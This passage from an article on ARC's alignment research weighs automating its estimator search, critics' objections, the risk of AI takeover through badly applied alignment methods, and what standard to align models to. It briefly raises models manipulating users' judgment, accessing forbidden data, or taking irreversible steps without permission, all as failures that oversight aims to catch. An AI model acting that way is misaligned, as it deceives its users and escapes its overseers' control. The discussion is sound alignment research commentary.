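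ARC is counting partly on the last of these. Its researchers already use AI systems extensively, and in the summer it was hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible. Winer says the search for estimators is extremely easy to divide up. One group could extend the method for multilayer perceptrons to transformers while another works on a different kind of computation. A proposed estimator for a random network is also easy to check against a very large sample. Language models have already written much of the code in ARC's estimation contest.

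But Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good only in the short term. The least developed parts of ARC's plan are conceptual. Nobody has settled what form an explanation should take or what standard of behavior to train toward. AI assistance may therefore speed up the search for estimators, where ARC has made the most progress, much more than this conceptual work. If so, working out the concepts in advance is more valuable, as Christiano argues, but automation is less likely to make the plan succeed if they aren't ready.

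### Other uses of researchers' time

Christiano also makes a strong argument for working on something else. He told a commenter that current systems don't push existing alignment methods to their limits, and that developers could substantially reduce the risk by using those methods more thoroughly. He thinks it fairly likely that an AI takeover will happen because developers apply the methods badly, even though the methods could work in principle. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, and said that technical people should work on reducing this kind of failure by default.

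He also believes the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. His case for ARC is therefore compatible with most researchers working elsewhere.

The commenter was much less optimistic than Christiano about existing methods. They thought that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, and that none of the techniques in use has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. If the commenter is right, improving existing methods is less useful and a backup is more valuable, but ARC's particular backup is no more likely to work.

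Matolcsi thinks ARC may well produce some useful technique along the way. He still considers it a poor use of time to pursue a plan that is very unlikely to work in the hope of such by-products, and he believes his former colleagues would agree if they shared his estimate of its chances. But he thinks ARC deserves credit for having a plan at all. If the plan fails, he says, people should judge ARC's results by the same standard as other interpretability research, most of which has no specific path to solving alignment.

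Another commenter warned that greatly compressed explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks could help developers build more efficient systems. This may be less of a problem because ARC expects an explanation to be about as large as the model. But a method that identified every structure in a model could still help people improve it.

### What to align a model to

Even a perfect estimator needs a definition of what to estimate, so the pipeline requires a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or the states of the world they lead to. Winer writes in ARC's overview that ARC has recently spent very little time on defining this function. He thinks useful work on it requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the wider field, and that few people have both.

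A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that analyzing a model could ever settle whether it had done what people intended. The commenter argued that whether an employee has done what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how the work affected other people and whether circumstances had changed. A model's computations, like an employee's thoughts, wouldn't determine all of these. The commenter accepted that explanations could provide strong assurance about more limited questions, such as whether a system had accessed forbidden data or taken an irreversible step without permission.

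This objection is right that an explanation can't determine the standard. But the pipeline could still work, since preventing the worst outcomes may not require a complete account of human intentions. Many catastrophes would be obvious to nearly everyone. Cases are harder when people disagree about what counts as harm or would change their minds after learning more.

Winer prefers an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. Developers would have to reward it for making the world better in the users' eventual judgment, but not for manipulating that judgment. Winer suspects that ARC's tools could do this if they work at all, but says ARC won't be able to test such techniques for years.
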